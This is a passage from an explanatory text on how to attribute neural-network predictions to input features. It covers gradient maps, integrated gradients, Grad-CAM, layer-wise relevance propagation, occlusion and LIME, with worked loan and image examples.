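The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, although x is the only input and produced the whole score. This problem is called *saturation*, and a lender could easily run into it. Suppose its model deducts one point for each £1,000 of debt up to £10,000 and nothing after that. An applicant who owes £12,000 has lost ten points, but the gradient with respect to debt is 0, so a lender that picked its reasons by gradient would leave debt out of the refusal letter.

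Gradients can also change abruptly where the output barely changes. For a function that returns the larger of two inputs, the gradient is nonzero only for the first input at (3.01, 3) and only for the second at (2.99, 3), although the output only falls from 3.01 to 3. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) treats this as a defect, on the grounds that a continuous prediction should have a continuous explanation. Networks built from units that output zero for negative inputs have many points where the gradient jumps in this way.

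In deep networks, the gradient can jump so often as the input changes that it looks random. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) called this *gradient shattering* in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. They built networks that map one number to another, with 200 units in each layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the plot of the gradients looked like white noise. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with each added layer. It falls much more slowly in networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the layer's output.

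This analysis covers untrained networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the effect, but training doesn't remove it. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, fed successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell to VGG-16, a widely used trained network. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster from frame to frame than the score did. Smilkov and colleagues altered a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. The network classified every version correctly, but the gradients for a single pixel varied widely. Two images that look identical to a doctor could therefore produce noticeably different saliency maps.

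### Gradient times input

The simplest repair multiplies each gradient by the value of the feature:

attribution of feature i = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

Here S is the class score and ∂S/∂xᵢ is its gradient with respect to feature i. The method aims to measure how much each feature contributes to the score, rather than how sensitive the score is to it, and it does this perfectly for a weighted sum. For the loan applicant, it gives the exact number of points each feature added to or subtracted from the score. It also ranks the two investments correctly.

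Multiplying the gradient by the input is less convincing for networks. In the saturated example it gives 2 × 0 = 0, so the flat stretch is still a problem. It also hides any pixel whose value is 0. Smilkov and colleagues note that if 0 stands for black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. The maps look sharper than plain gradients, but some of the sharpness may come from the photograph, because multiplying by an image with a crisp edge puts a crisp edge into the result.

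### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that much of the speckle in saliency maps came from meaningless local fluctuations. Their method, SmoothGrad, makes n copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, computes a map M for every copy and averages them:

smoothed map = (1/n) × [M(x + noise₁) + … + M(x + noiseₙ)]

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" (2017) averages the saliency maps of many copies of an image, each with random noise added. The paper settled on noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and reported little improvement beyond 50 copies.

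Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps were consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps, and their highlights fell on the object more often. This is weak evidence that the maps reflect the network's decisions more accurately. The researchers acknowledged that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing would erase correct information.

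The added noise can push a nearly white pixel past its maximum value, producing an input that is not a valid image. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes much of the noise that remains after smoothing to such samples, and puts their share at up to 12.6%. A little smoothing also doesn't fix saturation. In the example above, with x = 2 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, a noisy copy would have to land five standard deviations below the input to reach the slope, so the average gradient is still practically 0.

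### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by starting from a baseline, in this case an input that stands for the absence of anything to explain. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the actual input x and averages the gradients along the way. It then multiplies each feature's average by the distance the feature has travelled:

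attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

As t goes from 0 to 1, the point b + t(x − b) goes from the baseline to the input.

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient of the saturated function is 1 on the first half of the path, from 0 to 1, and 0 on the second half, so its average is ½. Multiplying that average by the distance from baseline to input, which is 2, gives x an attribution of 1. This equals the full rise in the score, from f(0) = 0 to f(2) = 1, whereas the plain gradient gives x an attribution of 0.

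The attributions always sum to the score at the input minus the score at the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call *completeness*. In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over a number of points, usually 20 to 300. Comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference in scores helps check whether it used enough points. A translation network that Sundararajan and colleagues examined needed between 100 and 1,000.

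They chose the method by *axioms*, properties they thought any attribution method should have. They had tried to think of experimental tests, but found none that could tell a badly behaved model from a badly behaved explanation method. One axiom is *sensitivity*. If the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and their scores differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients fail this at x = 2. Under a companion rule, a feature with no effect on the function must get zero attribution.

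Another axiom, *implementation invariance*, says that two networks that give the same output for every input must receive the same attributions, even if their layers differ. Gradients satisfy this axiom because they depend only on the function the network computes. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) confirms that SmoothGrad also satisfies it, while layer-wise relevance propagation does not. The axiom matters to loan applicants, who would have reason to complain if two lenders whose models score everyone identically gave different reasons for refusing the same application. It might matter less to a developer who wants to know how one particular network does its calculation.

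Methods that satisfy the axioms can still disagree. Suppose a lender's score is the lower of two numbers, one for income and one for savings, and an applicant has 1 for income and 3 for savings. With a baseline of 0 for both, integrated gradients gives income all the credit for the score of 1, because income is the lower number all along the path from the baseline. A rival method switches the features from baseline to actual value one at a time, averages their effects over the possible orders, and gives each feature ½. The credits add up to 1 under both methods, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one seems somewhat subjective.

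### The choice of baseline

For images, the usual baseline is a black picture. The formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, which is zero for black pixels, so they get no credit however much the network depends on them. With a white baseline, the same would happen to white pixels. If a network diagnosed a disease from a dark patch on an X-ray, a saliency map computed with a black baseline could leave that patch blank.

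Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero that conveys "a complete absence of signal". They note that an image of random noise would qualify as well as a black one. It is harder to say what an absence of signal would be for a loan application. The table applies integrated gradients to the invented loan model with three baselines, two of them the comparison groups that American lenders may use:

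| Baseline | Income | Debt | Time in job | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero for every feature | 3.0 | −3.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Average of those who only just passed | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Average of all applicants | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.2 | −2.4 |

Each row is complete and correct, but as with the American refusal letters, the main reason changes with the comparison. In the middle row, debt counts in the applicant's favour. The advice to choose a baseline that scores near zero doesn't single out one baseline, because the all-zero applicant scores 0 and the average of those who only just passed scores 0.1. Someone has to decide whom to compare the applicant with, and an explanation that doesn't state this baseline gives only one side of the comparison.

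### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM highlights regions of an image rather than single pixels. It applies to *convolutional* networks, which slide small filters over an image. Each filter produces a *feature map*, a grid that records how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each place. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) use the last convolutional layer, where they expect filters to respond to things like parts of objects, and where the grid still preserves the position of those parts.

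The method first computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map. It averages these gradients over each map to get that map's weight for the class, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative totals to zero:

weight of map k = average over all cells of ∂S/∂Aᵏ

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ weight of map k × Aᵏ)

Aᵏ is the k-th feature map. Suppose one map responds to whiskers and has a weight of 0.5 for "cat", and another responds to wheels and has a weight of −0.2. A cell with activations of 4 and 1 in these maps gets 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. A cell with activations of 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which is set to 0.

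Grad-CAM produces a different heatmap for each class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map covers the cat and the "dog" map covers the dog. Grad-CAM also located objects more accurately than plain gradients with the same network, with an error rate of 56.5% against 61.1% when each method had one guess. But the map is coarse. In VGG-16, the grid has 14 × 14 cells for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels. The last step also removes all the evidence against the class, which a developer looking for errors would want to see.

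### Guided backpropagation

The sharpest pictures come from guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, devised to show what the higher layers of a network respond to. It changes one rule in the backward pass. Let y be the sum that went into a unit and R the gradient that arrives at the unit from the layer above:

ordinary gradient: pass on R if y > 0, otherwise 0

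guided backpropagation: pass on R if y > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

If a ReLU unit's activation y is 2 and the signal R passed back to it is −0.4, ordinary backpropagation passes on −0.4, while guided backpropagation passes on 0. Guided backpropagation also requires R to be positive, which removes signals from units that would lower the activation of interest. Springenberg and colleagues state that the result is not a true gradient.

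The pictures are clean, with recognisable outlines and little speckle, but they may have little to do with the decision. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class one asks about. Such a network has learned nothing, so there is no learned reason for the picture to show. In a trained VGG-16 given a photo of a tabby cat, they found that the picture stayed almost the same when they asked about randomly chosen other classes. The plain, noisy saliency map changed a great deal. (Some gradient methods also fail tests in which researchers randomise a trained network's weights.)

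Selvaraju and colleagues multiply Grad-CAM maps by guided backpropagation maps to add detail that Grad-CAM lacks, such as the stripes of a tiger cat. But if Nie and colleagues are right, guided backpropagation largely reproduces whatever the photograph contains in the region Grad-CAM highlights. The stripes could then appear in the combined map even if the network had not used them.

### Reading a gradient map

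In a plain saliency map, the bright pixels are those where small changes would move the score more than small changes elsewhere, for this image and this class. Integrated gradients divides the difference between the image's score and the score of a specified baseline among the pixels. A dark pixel can still be important in either kind of map, because saturation can darken it in a plain saliency map and a badly chosen baseline can darken it with integrated gradients.

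Saliency maps also don't show whether two features matter separately or only in combination, as Samek and Müller point out. Ancona and colleagues proved that, unless the model behaves like a weighted sum, attributions from the gradient methods they compared can't correctly predict how the score changes for every set of features one might remove. One number per feature is not enough to describe the interactions. The maps mark only pixels, so a doctor who sees a bright rim around a lesion must guess whether the network relied on the lesion's shape, its brightness or something else.

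Ancona and colleagues warn that people tend to prefer explanations that match their expectations, so a map that looks sensible deserves some suspicion. A map's appearance also depends on how the software draws it. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and unless the software caps those values, the whole map can come out almost black.

The maps are more useful for suggesting possible problems that someone then checks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, and noticed that atoms with different neighbours got identical attributions. They inspected the network's design and found that it did not properly combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

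All these methods need access to the model's internals. A bank that buys a scoring model whose internals are secret, or uses one through a supplier's online service, normally can't get its gradients unless the supplier provides them.

Gradient methods remain in use, and recent work has applied them to quantities other than pixels. In *One Wave To Explain Them All*, Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025) call pixel heatmaps the standard for images, sound and three-dimensional data, but argue that pixels are the wrong unit. They describe the input by *wavelet coefficients*, numbers that record patterns of different sizes at different places, and compute the gradient for each coefficient. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients need almost no changes to work this way. For a photograph of an elephant, the method separates the fine texture of the trunk and ears from their contours and coarse edges,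 all of which the network used. In their tests, it matched or beat existing gradient methods on images, sound and three-dimensional data. A texture is closer than a pixel to something a person can name, but the user still has to work out that it belongs to a trunk and choose a baseline or a noise level.

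## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a model's score among its inputs directly, whereas gradient methods need an extra step, such as a baseline, to do so. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP.

### Sharing out the score

LRP first runs the network as usual and records every activation. The score for the class in question becomes the total *relevance*. Starting at the output, each unit passes its relevance back to the units that fed it, with more going to those that contributed more to its activation. A unit's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units it fed. The relevance that reaches each input feature is that feature's attribution.

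Each unit has to pass on all the relevance it receives, so the total is the same in every layer:

score = sum of relevances in the last hidden layer = … = sum of relevances of the inputs

In layer-wise relevance propagation, the attributions add up to the model's score, a property called *conservation*. Integrated gradients has a similar property, completeness, but its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and a baseline's score.

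Positive relevance is evidence for the class and negative relevance is evidence against it. Bach and colleagues tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits by computing relevance for the class "6" on an image of a 2. The lower part of the 2 received positive relevance, but the negative relevance of the arc at the top, which a 6 doesn't have, outweighed it.

For the weighted-sum loan model, LRP gives the obvious answer: 3.0 for income, −3.6 for debt and 0.4 for time in the job. But conservation alone doesn't require this. Sharing out the score of −0.2 in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution would give income −0.09, debt −0.10 and time in the job −0.01. The total is still right, but income now counts against the applicant. Bach and colleagues gave a similar counterexample, and stressed that they had defined LRP by constraints that many algorithms can satisfy. Montavon,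 Bach and colleagues pointed out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) that even a map that gives the whole score to the first pixel conserves relevance.

### The propagation rules

A usable method therefore needs a rule for dividing each unit's relevance. Let zᵢⱼ be the contribution of unit i to unit j, which is the activation of i times the weight between them. These are the shares of unit j's relevance that go back to unit i:

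basic rule: zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ

epsilon rule: zᵢⱼ / (Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + ε)

gamma rule: (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / Σᵢ (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺)

positive-only rule (z-plus): zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁺

The superscript plus means that negative contributions count as 0, and ε has the same sign as the sum next to it. Most units also add a constant, the *bias*, to their sum. In the basic, epsilon and gamma rules, the bias usually receives a share of the relevance that never reaches an input, so conservation is only approximate in practice.

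The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. For example, a unit with a relevance of 1 that received contributions of 10 and −9.9 passes back 100 and −99. The epsilon rule prevents this by making the denominator larger. With ε = 1, the same unit passes back about 9.1 and −9.0, and most of its relevance disappears. The gamma rule gives positive contributions extra weight and approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows. The positive-only rule is also the α = 1, β = 0 case of the *alpha-beta* rules from the 2015 paper, which multiply the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, with α − β = 1.

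Practitioners usually mix these rules. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, recommend the following for image classifiers:

| Part of the network | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| The very top, where the function is simple | Basic |
| Fully connected layers (every unit feeds every unit in the next layer) and the topmost convolutional layers | Epsilon |
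| Lower convolutional layers | Gamma or alpha-beta |
| First layer | A special rule that depends on the values the inputs can take |

The rules for the lower layers favour positive contributions because it is hard to say whether a single pixel had a positive or negative effect after so many non-linear steps. They assign relevance to a group of pixels together. The special rule for pixels uses the lowest and highest possible pixel values, so a pixel with a value of 0 can receive relevance, which it cannot with gradient times input.

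### A network worked through by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and no biases:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) = 4

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) = 2

output = h₁ + h₂ = 6

The total relevance is 6. The hidden units contributed 4 and 2 to the output, so they receive 4 and 2.

Under the basic rule, h₁ passes 3 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because those were their contributions. The contributions to h₂ were 3 and −1, so it passes back 3 and −1, which gives x₁ a total of 6 and x₂ a total of 0. The positive-only rule gives the same result for h₁, but x₁ made the only positive contribution to h₂, so it receives all of h₂'s relevance of 2. The totals are then 5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The table also shows the epsilon and gamma rules, applied to the lower layer only.

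| Rule | h₁ passes to x₁, x₂ | h₂ passes to x₁, x₂ | Total for x₁ | Total for x₂ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 3, 1 | 3, −1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 2.4, 0.8 | 2, −0.67 | 4.4 | 0.13 | 4.53 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3, 1 | 2.4, −0.4 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Positive-only | 3, 1 | 2, 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Both (6, 0) and (5, 1) are defensible. While x₁ is larger than x₂ and both are positive, the output is exactly 2 × x₁, so it seems x₂ should get no relevance. But if x₁ were 0, x₂ alone would still produce an output of 1. Averaging over the orders in which the features can be switched on from zero gives a compromise, (5.5, 0.5). All three answers add up to 6, so conservation can't determine which is right.

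Gradient times input, an existing method, gives the same answer as the basic rule here, because the gradient is 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues prove that LRP with the basic rule in every layer always agrees with gradient times input in a common type of network, one without biases whose units replace negative sums with zero (*rectified linear units*, or ReLUs). Each unit's relevance is its activation times some factor. When the basic rule divides by the unit's sum, the activation cancels, and the factors then pass backwards through the weights exactly as gradients do.

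### Deep Taylor decomposition

LRP's rules began as heuristics. Montavon and colleagues tried to derive them from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by a linear one. They choose a *root*, a point where the score is 0. Each feature's attribution is the gradient at the root times the difference between the feature's actual value and its value at the root. For a photograph of a building, a good root would be the same photograph with the building blurred.

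Such a root is hard to find for a deep network. The nearest one may look identical to the original photograph, which makes the map uninformative. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids this search by expanding each unit separately around inputs at which that unit just switches off.

In the worked network, h₂ switches off when x₁ = x₂. If the root is (0, 0), x₁ must rise by 3 and x₂ by 1 to reach the actual input. Multiplying these changes by the weights, 1 and −1, gives 3 and −1, as in the basic rule. If the root is (1, 1), only x₁ must rise, by 2, which gives 2 and 0, as in the positive-only rule. The gamma rule with γ = 1 corresponds to a root between them, at (0.6, 0.6). Choosing a rule therefore, in effect, sets a separate baseline for each unit.

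If the inputs may take any value, the nearest root for h₂ is (2, 2), and each input receives a relevance of 1. Doing the same for h₁ gives each input 2, so x₁ and x₂ both end up with 3. This is also an LRP rule, meant for first layers with unrestricted inputs, and it conserves the total relevance of 6.

Montavon and colleagues tested deep Taylor decomposition on a small network trained to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. A single Taylor expansion of the whole network lost a large part of the relevance. Deep Taylor decomposition conserved the relevance and assigned most of it to the digit from 0 to 3.

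The derivation assumes that a hidden unit's relevance behaves locally like its activation times a constant. This is true at the output but only plausible in earlier layers. Leon Sixt and Tim Landgraf found a more basic problem in 2022. If the roots stay fixed when the input changes slightly, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to gradient times input, and if the roots may move with the input, it can justify any explanation. So the theory makes a rule's assumptions explicit but does not show that they are correct.

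### What its developers claimed

Samek and Müller wrote in a 2019 survey that LRP gives good explanations with very little computation, because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. On VGG-16, Samek and colleagues produced about 204 LRP explanations a second, compared with 5.8 for a smoothed version of integrated gradients and 2.4 for a method that covers patches of the image in turn. The difference would matter to a validator who wants to explain every decision in a large data set.

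Samek and Müller also wrote that LRP does not suffer from gradient shattering because it doesn't rely on gradients. This is too broad, because whether LRP avoids the problem depends on the rules one chooses. Where the basic rule equals gradient times input, it must have the same problem, and Samek and colleagues concede in their chapter that the rule becomes noisy in deep networks. The gamma rule gives smoother results because it favours positive weights in the backward pass.

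LRP also works on models other than neural networks. Bach and colleagues applied it to kernel-based classifiers that count small visual patterns in an image. Later researchers rewrote some clustering methods, which sort data into groups without labels, as equivalent neural networks, with no retraining. They could then use LRP to explain why a case belonged to a group.

In exchange for the speed, LRP needs access to every layer and suitable rules for each type of layer.

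### Maps that barely depend on the later layers

The most serious objection is to the rules that favour positive contributions. In *When Explanations Lie*, first posted in 2019, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) argued that these rules gradually lose the information about which class the map is meant to explain.

For example, suppose every layer has two units and uses the positive-only rule. At each step back, the first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. An explanation of "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and an explanation of "dog" starts with all of it on the second. One layer down, the first unit holds 70% of the relevance for "cat" and 40% for "dog". After two layers the figures are 61% and 52%, and after five they are 57.2% and 57.0%, so the two explanations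 are almost the same.

In general, each step back through a layer multiplies the relevances by a matrix, and under the positive-only rule this matrix has no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of one fixed pattern. Software normally rescales a heatmap before drawing it, so these multiples look the same, apart from a possible change of sign. The last layers, which decide between "cat" and "dog", therefore have almost no influence on the map. Negative entries can prevent this by preserving differences between starting vectors.

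The proof applies most directly to fully connected layers. In convolutional layers, each unit sees only part of the image, so the convergence is slower or happens separately at each location. Sixt and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on 200 images, using networks that included VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper network with skip connections. They scored how similar the map for the correct class was to the map for a random class, with 1 meaning identical. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, the positive-only rule applied to VGG-16 gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

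| Method | What Sixt and colleagues found |
| --- | --- |
| Positive-only rule; deep Taylor decomposition with the rules that keep relevance positive | Converges, by proof and in tests |
| Alpha-beta rule with α = 2, β = 1 | Converges in tests |
| Alpha-beta rule with α = 5, β = 4 | Converges considerably on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16; noisy maps |
| Basic rule at the top, alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers | Helps on VGG-16, but only coarsely; doesn't solve the problem on ResNet-50 |
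| Guided backpropagation | Also fails, for a different reason |
| Basic rule; DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference input | Does not converge |
| SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM | Outside the argument, because they use ordinary gradients |

The proof does not cover the epsilon rule, or the gamma rule with a moderate γ, because both can pass back negative shares. With a very large γ, however, the gamma rule is close to the positive-only rule.

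Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed the problem because standard test images usually show a single object and nobody knows what the correct map should look like. They add that the failure may not matter in every application. For example, local low-level features may be enough to predict Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, which contain little conflicting evidence for the map to separate.

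The choice of propagation rule would matter when explaining a loan refusal. A credit-scoring network is likely to consist of fully connected layers, and the applicant wants to know what counted against them. A rule that drops opposing contributions at every layer is a poor way to show this.

LRP's developers accept part of the criticism. Samek and colleagues say that the positive-only rule tends to be too unselective for image classifiers, which is one reason to mix rules. But they suggest it as a default for an unfamiliar ReLU network. They also chose it for the image-processing part of a network that answers questions about pictures, because it had done better there than a mixture. According to Sixt and colleagues, mixing helps only where the upper layers can change the broad distribution of relevance, and the finer details of the map still come from the lower layers.

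The 2020 review by Samek and colleagues traces some of the trouble to the quantity people explain. A network's raw score for "passenger car" can also rise when it sees a locomotive. They therefore explain the evidence for the car relative to the other classes. In their example, the locomotive contributes positively to the raw score but counts against "passenger car" in the relative version. This answers a better question, but it doesn't stop the matrices below from converging. Sixt and colleagues examined similar contrastive methods and found that the underlying problem remained. (LRP's developers also dispute some of the randomisation tests that critics use.)

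### From pixels to concepts

Like gradient maps, LRP's heatmaps show where in the input the evidence for a prediction is, but not what concept it represents. However, LRP also computes a relevance for every hidden unit, so one can stop the backward pass at a hidden layer and add up the relevance of the units that represent a concept, such as fur, to estimate how much that concept contributed to the prediction.

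*Concept relevance propagation*, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues published in 2023, continues from there to the input. It keeps the relevance of one chosen unit, sets the relevance of the other units in that layer to zero, and propagates what remains backwards to produce a heatmap of the chosen unit's part in the decision. It also shows example images in which the unit was especially relevant, to help people work out what the unit stands for.

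In the worked network, following h₁ alone gives x₂ a relevance of 1, and following h₂ alone gives −1. These opposite roles cancel out under the basic rule, so x₂ has a total relevance of 0, which wrongly suggests that the network ignored it. The maps still depend on the choice of rule. Someone also has to name each unit, and no single name will fit a unit that responds to several unrelated things.

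### Transformers and recent work

Since 2019, much of the work on LRP has moved to *transformers*, the networks behind current language models. A transformer divides text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Its attention layers update each token with a weighted average of information from other tokens. The network computes the weights separately for each text by comparing the tokens and applying *softmax*, which turns numbers into positive shares that add up to 1.

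LRP's original rules assume that weights are fixed. In an attention layer, both the weight and the information it multiplies depend on the input, so LRP needs a rule for dividing the relevance of their product between them. Researchers had already faced this problem in LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step and uses "gates" to control how much of a signal passes. Samek and colleagues report that giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate worked best in standard LSTMs.

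Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf developed an early method for explaining transformers. According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), the method combines deep Taylor decomposition with rules for attention and skip connections, and produces a separate map for each class. Displaying the attention weights, a common alternative, shows only one part of the calculation.

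Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP in 2024. It splits the relevance of a product equally between the attention weights and the values they multiply, then uses a Taylor expansion to pass relevance back through softmax to the comparisons that set the weights. An alternative, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and gives them no relevance, which is like giving no relevance to the gate in an LSTM.

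The equal split makes the explanation depend on the order of calculation, even when that order doesn't change the answer. Suppose a program multiplies three numbers, a, b and c. If it computes a × b first, c receives half the relevance and the others a quarter each. If it computes b × c first, a receives half. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares both versions of LRP with leave-one-out, which removes one part of the input at a time and measures how the output changes. As the title indicates, the results can differ.

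Transformers receive each token's position as well as its identity, which lets them tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods broke conservation because they ignored position. Their method treats each input as a pair of token and position, with new rules for the common ways of encoding position.

Other work makes LRP easier to run. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which is meant to remove the need for separate LRP code for every new network design. It works backwards through the record of operations that standard software already keeps for computing gradients. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a simpler implementation for forecasting models. It modifies the gradient at certain layers and multiplies the result by the input to get relevances, then averages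 their sizes over many cases. The averaging turns local explanations into a global score for each variable, which is closer to what a validator needs.

LRP can also run as part of the system it explains. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to score tokens while a model that handles images and text generates an answer. It does this to reduce hallucinations, such as descriptions of objects that are not in the picture.

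## Methods that probe a model from outside

Gradient maps and LRP require access to a network's internals, which the people who have to vouch for a model often lack. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied the models. Anyone who can submit inputs and read outputs can still test a model by changing the input and checking whether the score changes.

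### Hiding part of the input

*Occlusion* hides one part of the input at a time:

attribution of part i = f(x) − f(x with part i hidden)

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used occlusion in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to check whether an image classifier recognised objects or only their surroundings. They slid a grey square across each photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

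Occlusion works on any model, but it needs a separate run for each part of the input. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels, so even a coarse map takes 197 runs, including one for the original. Occlusion also misses duplicated evidence. If the photograph shows two Pomeranians, covering either one alone may not change the model's output, and both then get an attribution of about 0.

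*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides many parts of an image at once. It covers the image with thousands of random masks in turn, each drawn on a coarse grid and enlarged so that its edges are soft. A pixel's importance is the model's average score over the masks that leave it visible. When ResNet-50 reported a cow in a photograph of sheep, the importance map showed that the model had mistaken the one black sheep for a cow.

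*Meaningful perturbation* searches for the best mask instead of drawing masks at random. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse:

best mask = the m that minimises λ × (area hidden by m) + f(x with m applied)

The number λ sets how strongly the method penalizes hiding more of the image. "Hiding" can mean blurring the region, filling it with one colour or adding noise. The result is easy to check by applying the mask and looking at the score. A heatmap from another method had highlighted the back bumper of a truck, but when Fong and Vedaldi blurred the bumper, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850, so the bumper can't have been essential.

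The published version of meaningful perturbation finds the mask with 300 steps of gradient descent, so an examiner who sees only inputs and outputs can't run it as it stands. Samek and Müller nevertheless call the method model-agnostic, meaning that it works for any type of model.

### Inputs the model has never seen

All these methods compare the output with and without part of the input. A network usually needs a value for every pixel, so the removed part must be replaced with something else, and a photograph with a grey square in it may be unlike anything in the training data. Fong and Vedaldi ran into this problem when their search found masks that changed the network's output without removing the object. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp marks to the sky but left the pole in place. They reduced the problem by forcing masks to be smooth and shifting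 them slightly at random.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much masking alone disturbs a network. When they blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph, ResNet-50 classified it as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on the patches. With a quarter of an image hidden, most of the network's predictions were unrelated to the image's content. An occlusion map of such a network therefore partly reflects the effect of the black squares themselves.

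A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches and can run with some of them left out. Jain and colleagues found that its answer often stayed the same even after they removed large parts of the image. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out also helped it cope with missing patches, but the explanation then describes the retrained network rather than the one in use.

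Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a network that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan but changed its prediction to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible. Their remedy, which needs only the model's outputs, is a linear adjustment to the scores, fitted so that the prediction for a masked input agrees with the prediction for the full one. On medical images, exam questions and patient records, this was competitive with retraining and other computationally intensive remedies, and sometimes better.

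The attributions then describe the model plus its adjustment. The adjustment also pushes the model toward its original answer even when a mask has removed the evidence for that answer, so it might hide some real effects. Sridhar and colleagues also warn that a dishonest lender could exploit the model's odd behaviour on masked inputs to conceal its use of race or sex.

### LIME: a simple model of the neighbourhood

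*LIME*, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model to the results of many such trials. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many variants of the case, for example 5,000, by switching off random parts.
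3. Run the model on each variant.
4. Give each variant a weight that falls with its distance from the original case.
5. Fit a weighted sum of a few parts to the model's outputs, counting errors on heavily weighted variants more.

The last two steps choose the simple model g that minimises

Σ weight(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², where weight(z) = exp(−distance(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is a variant, f is the original model and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. The coefficients of g are the explanation. For loan data, where "switching off" a debt makes little sense, LIME varies the feature values instead. LIME became well known for showing that a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the photos.

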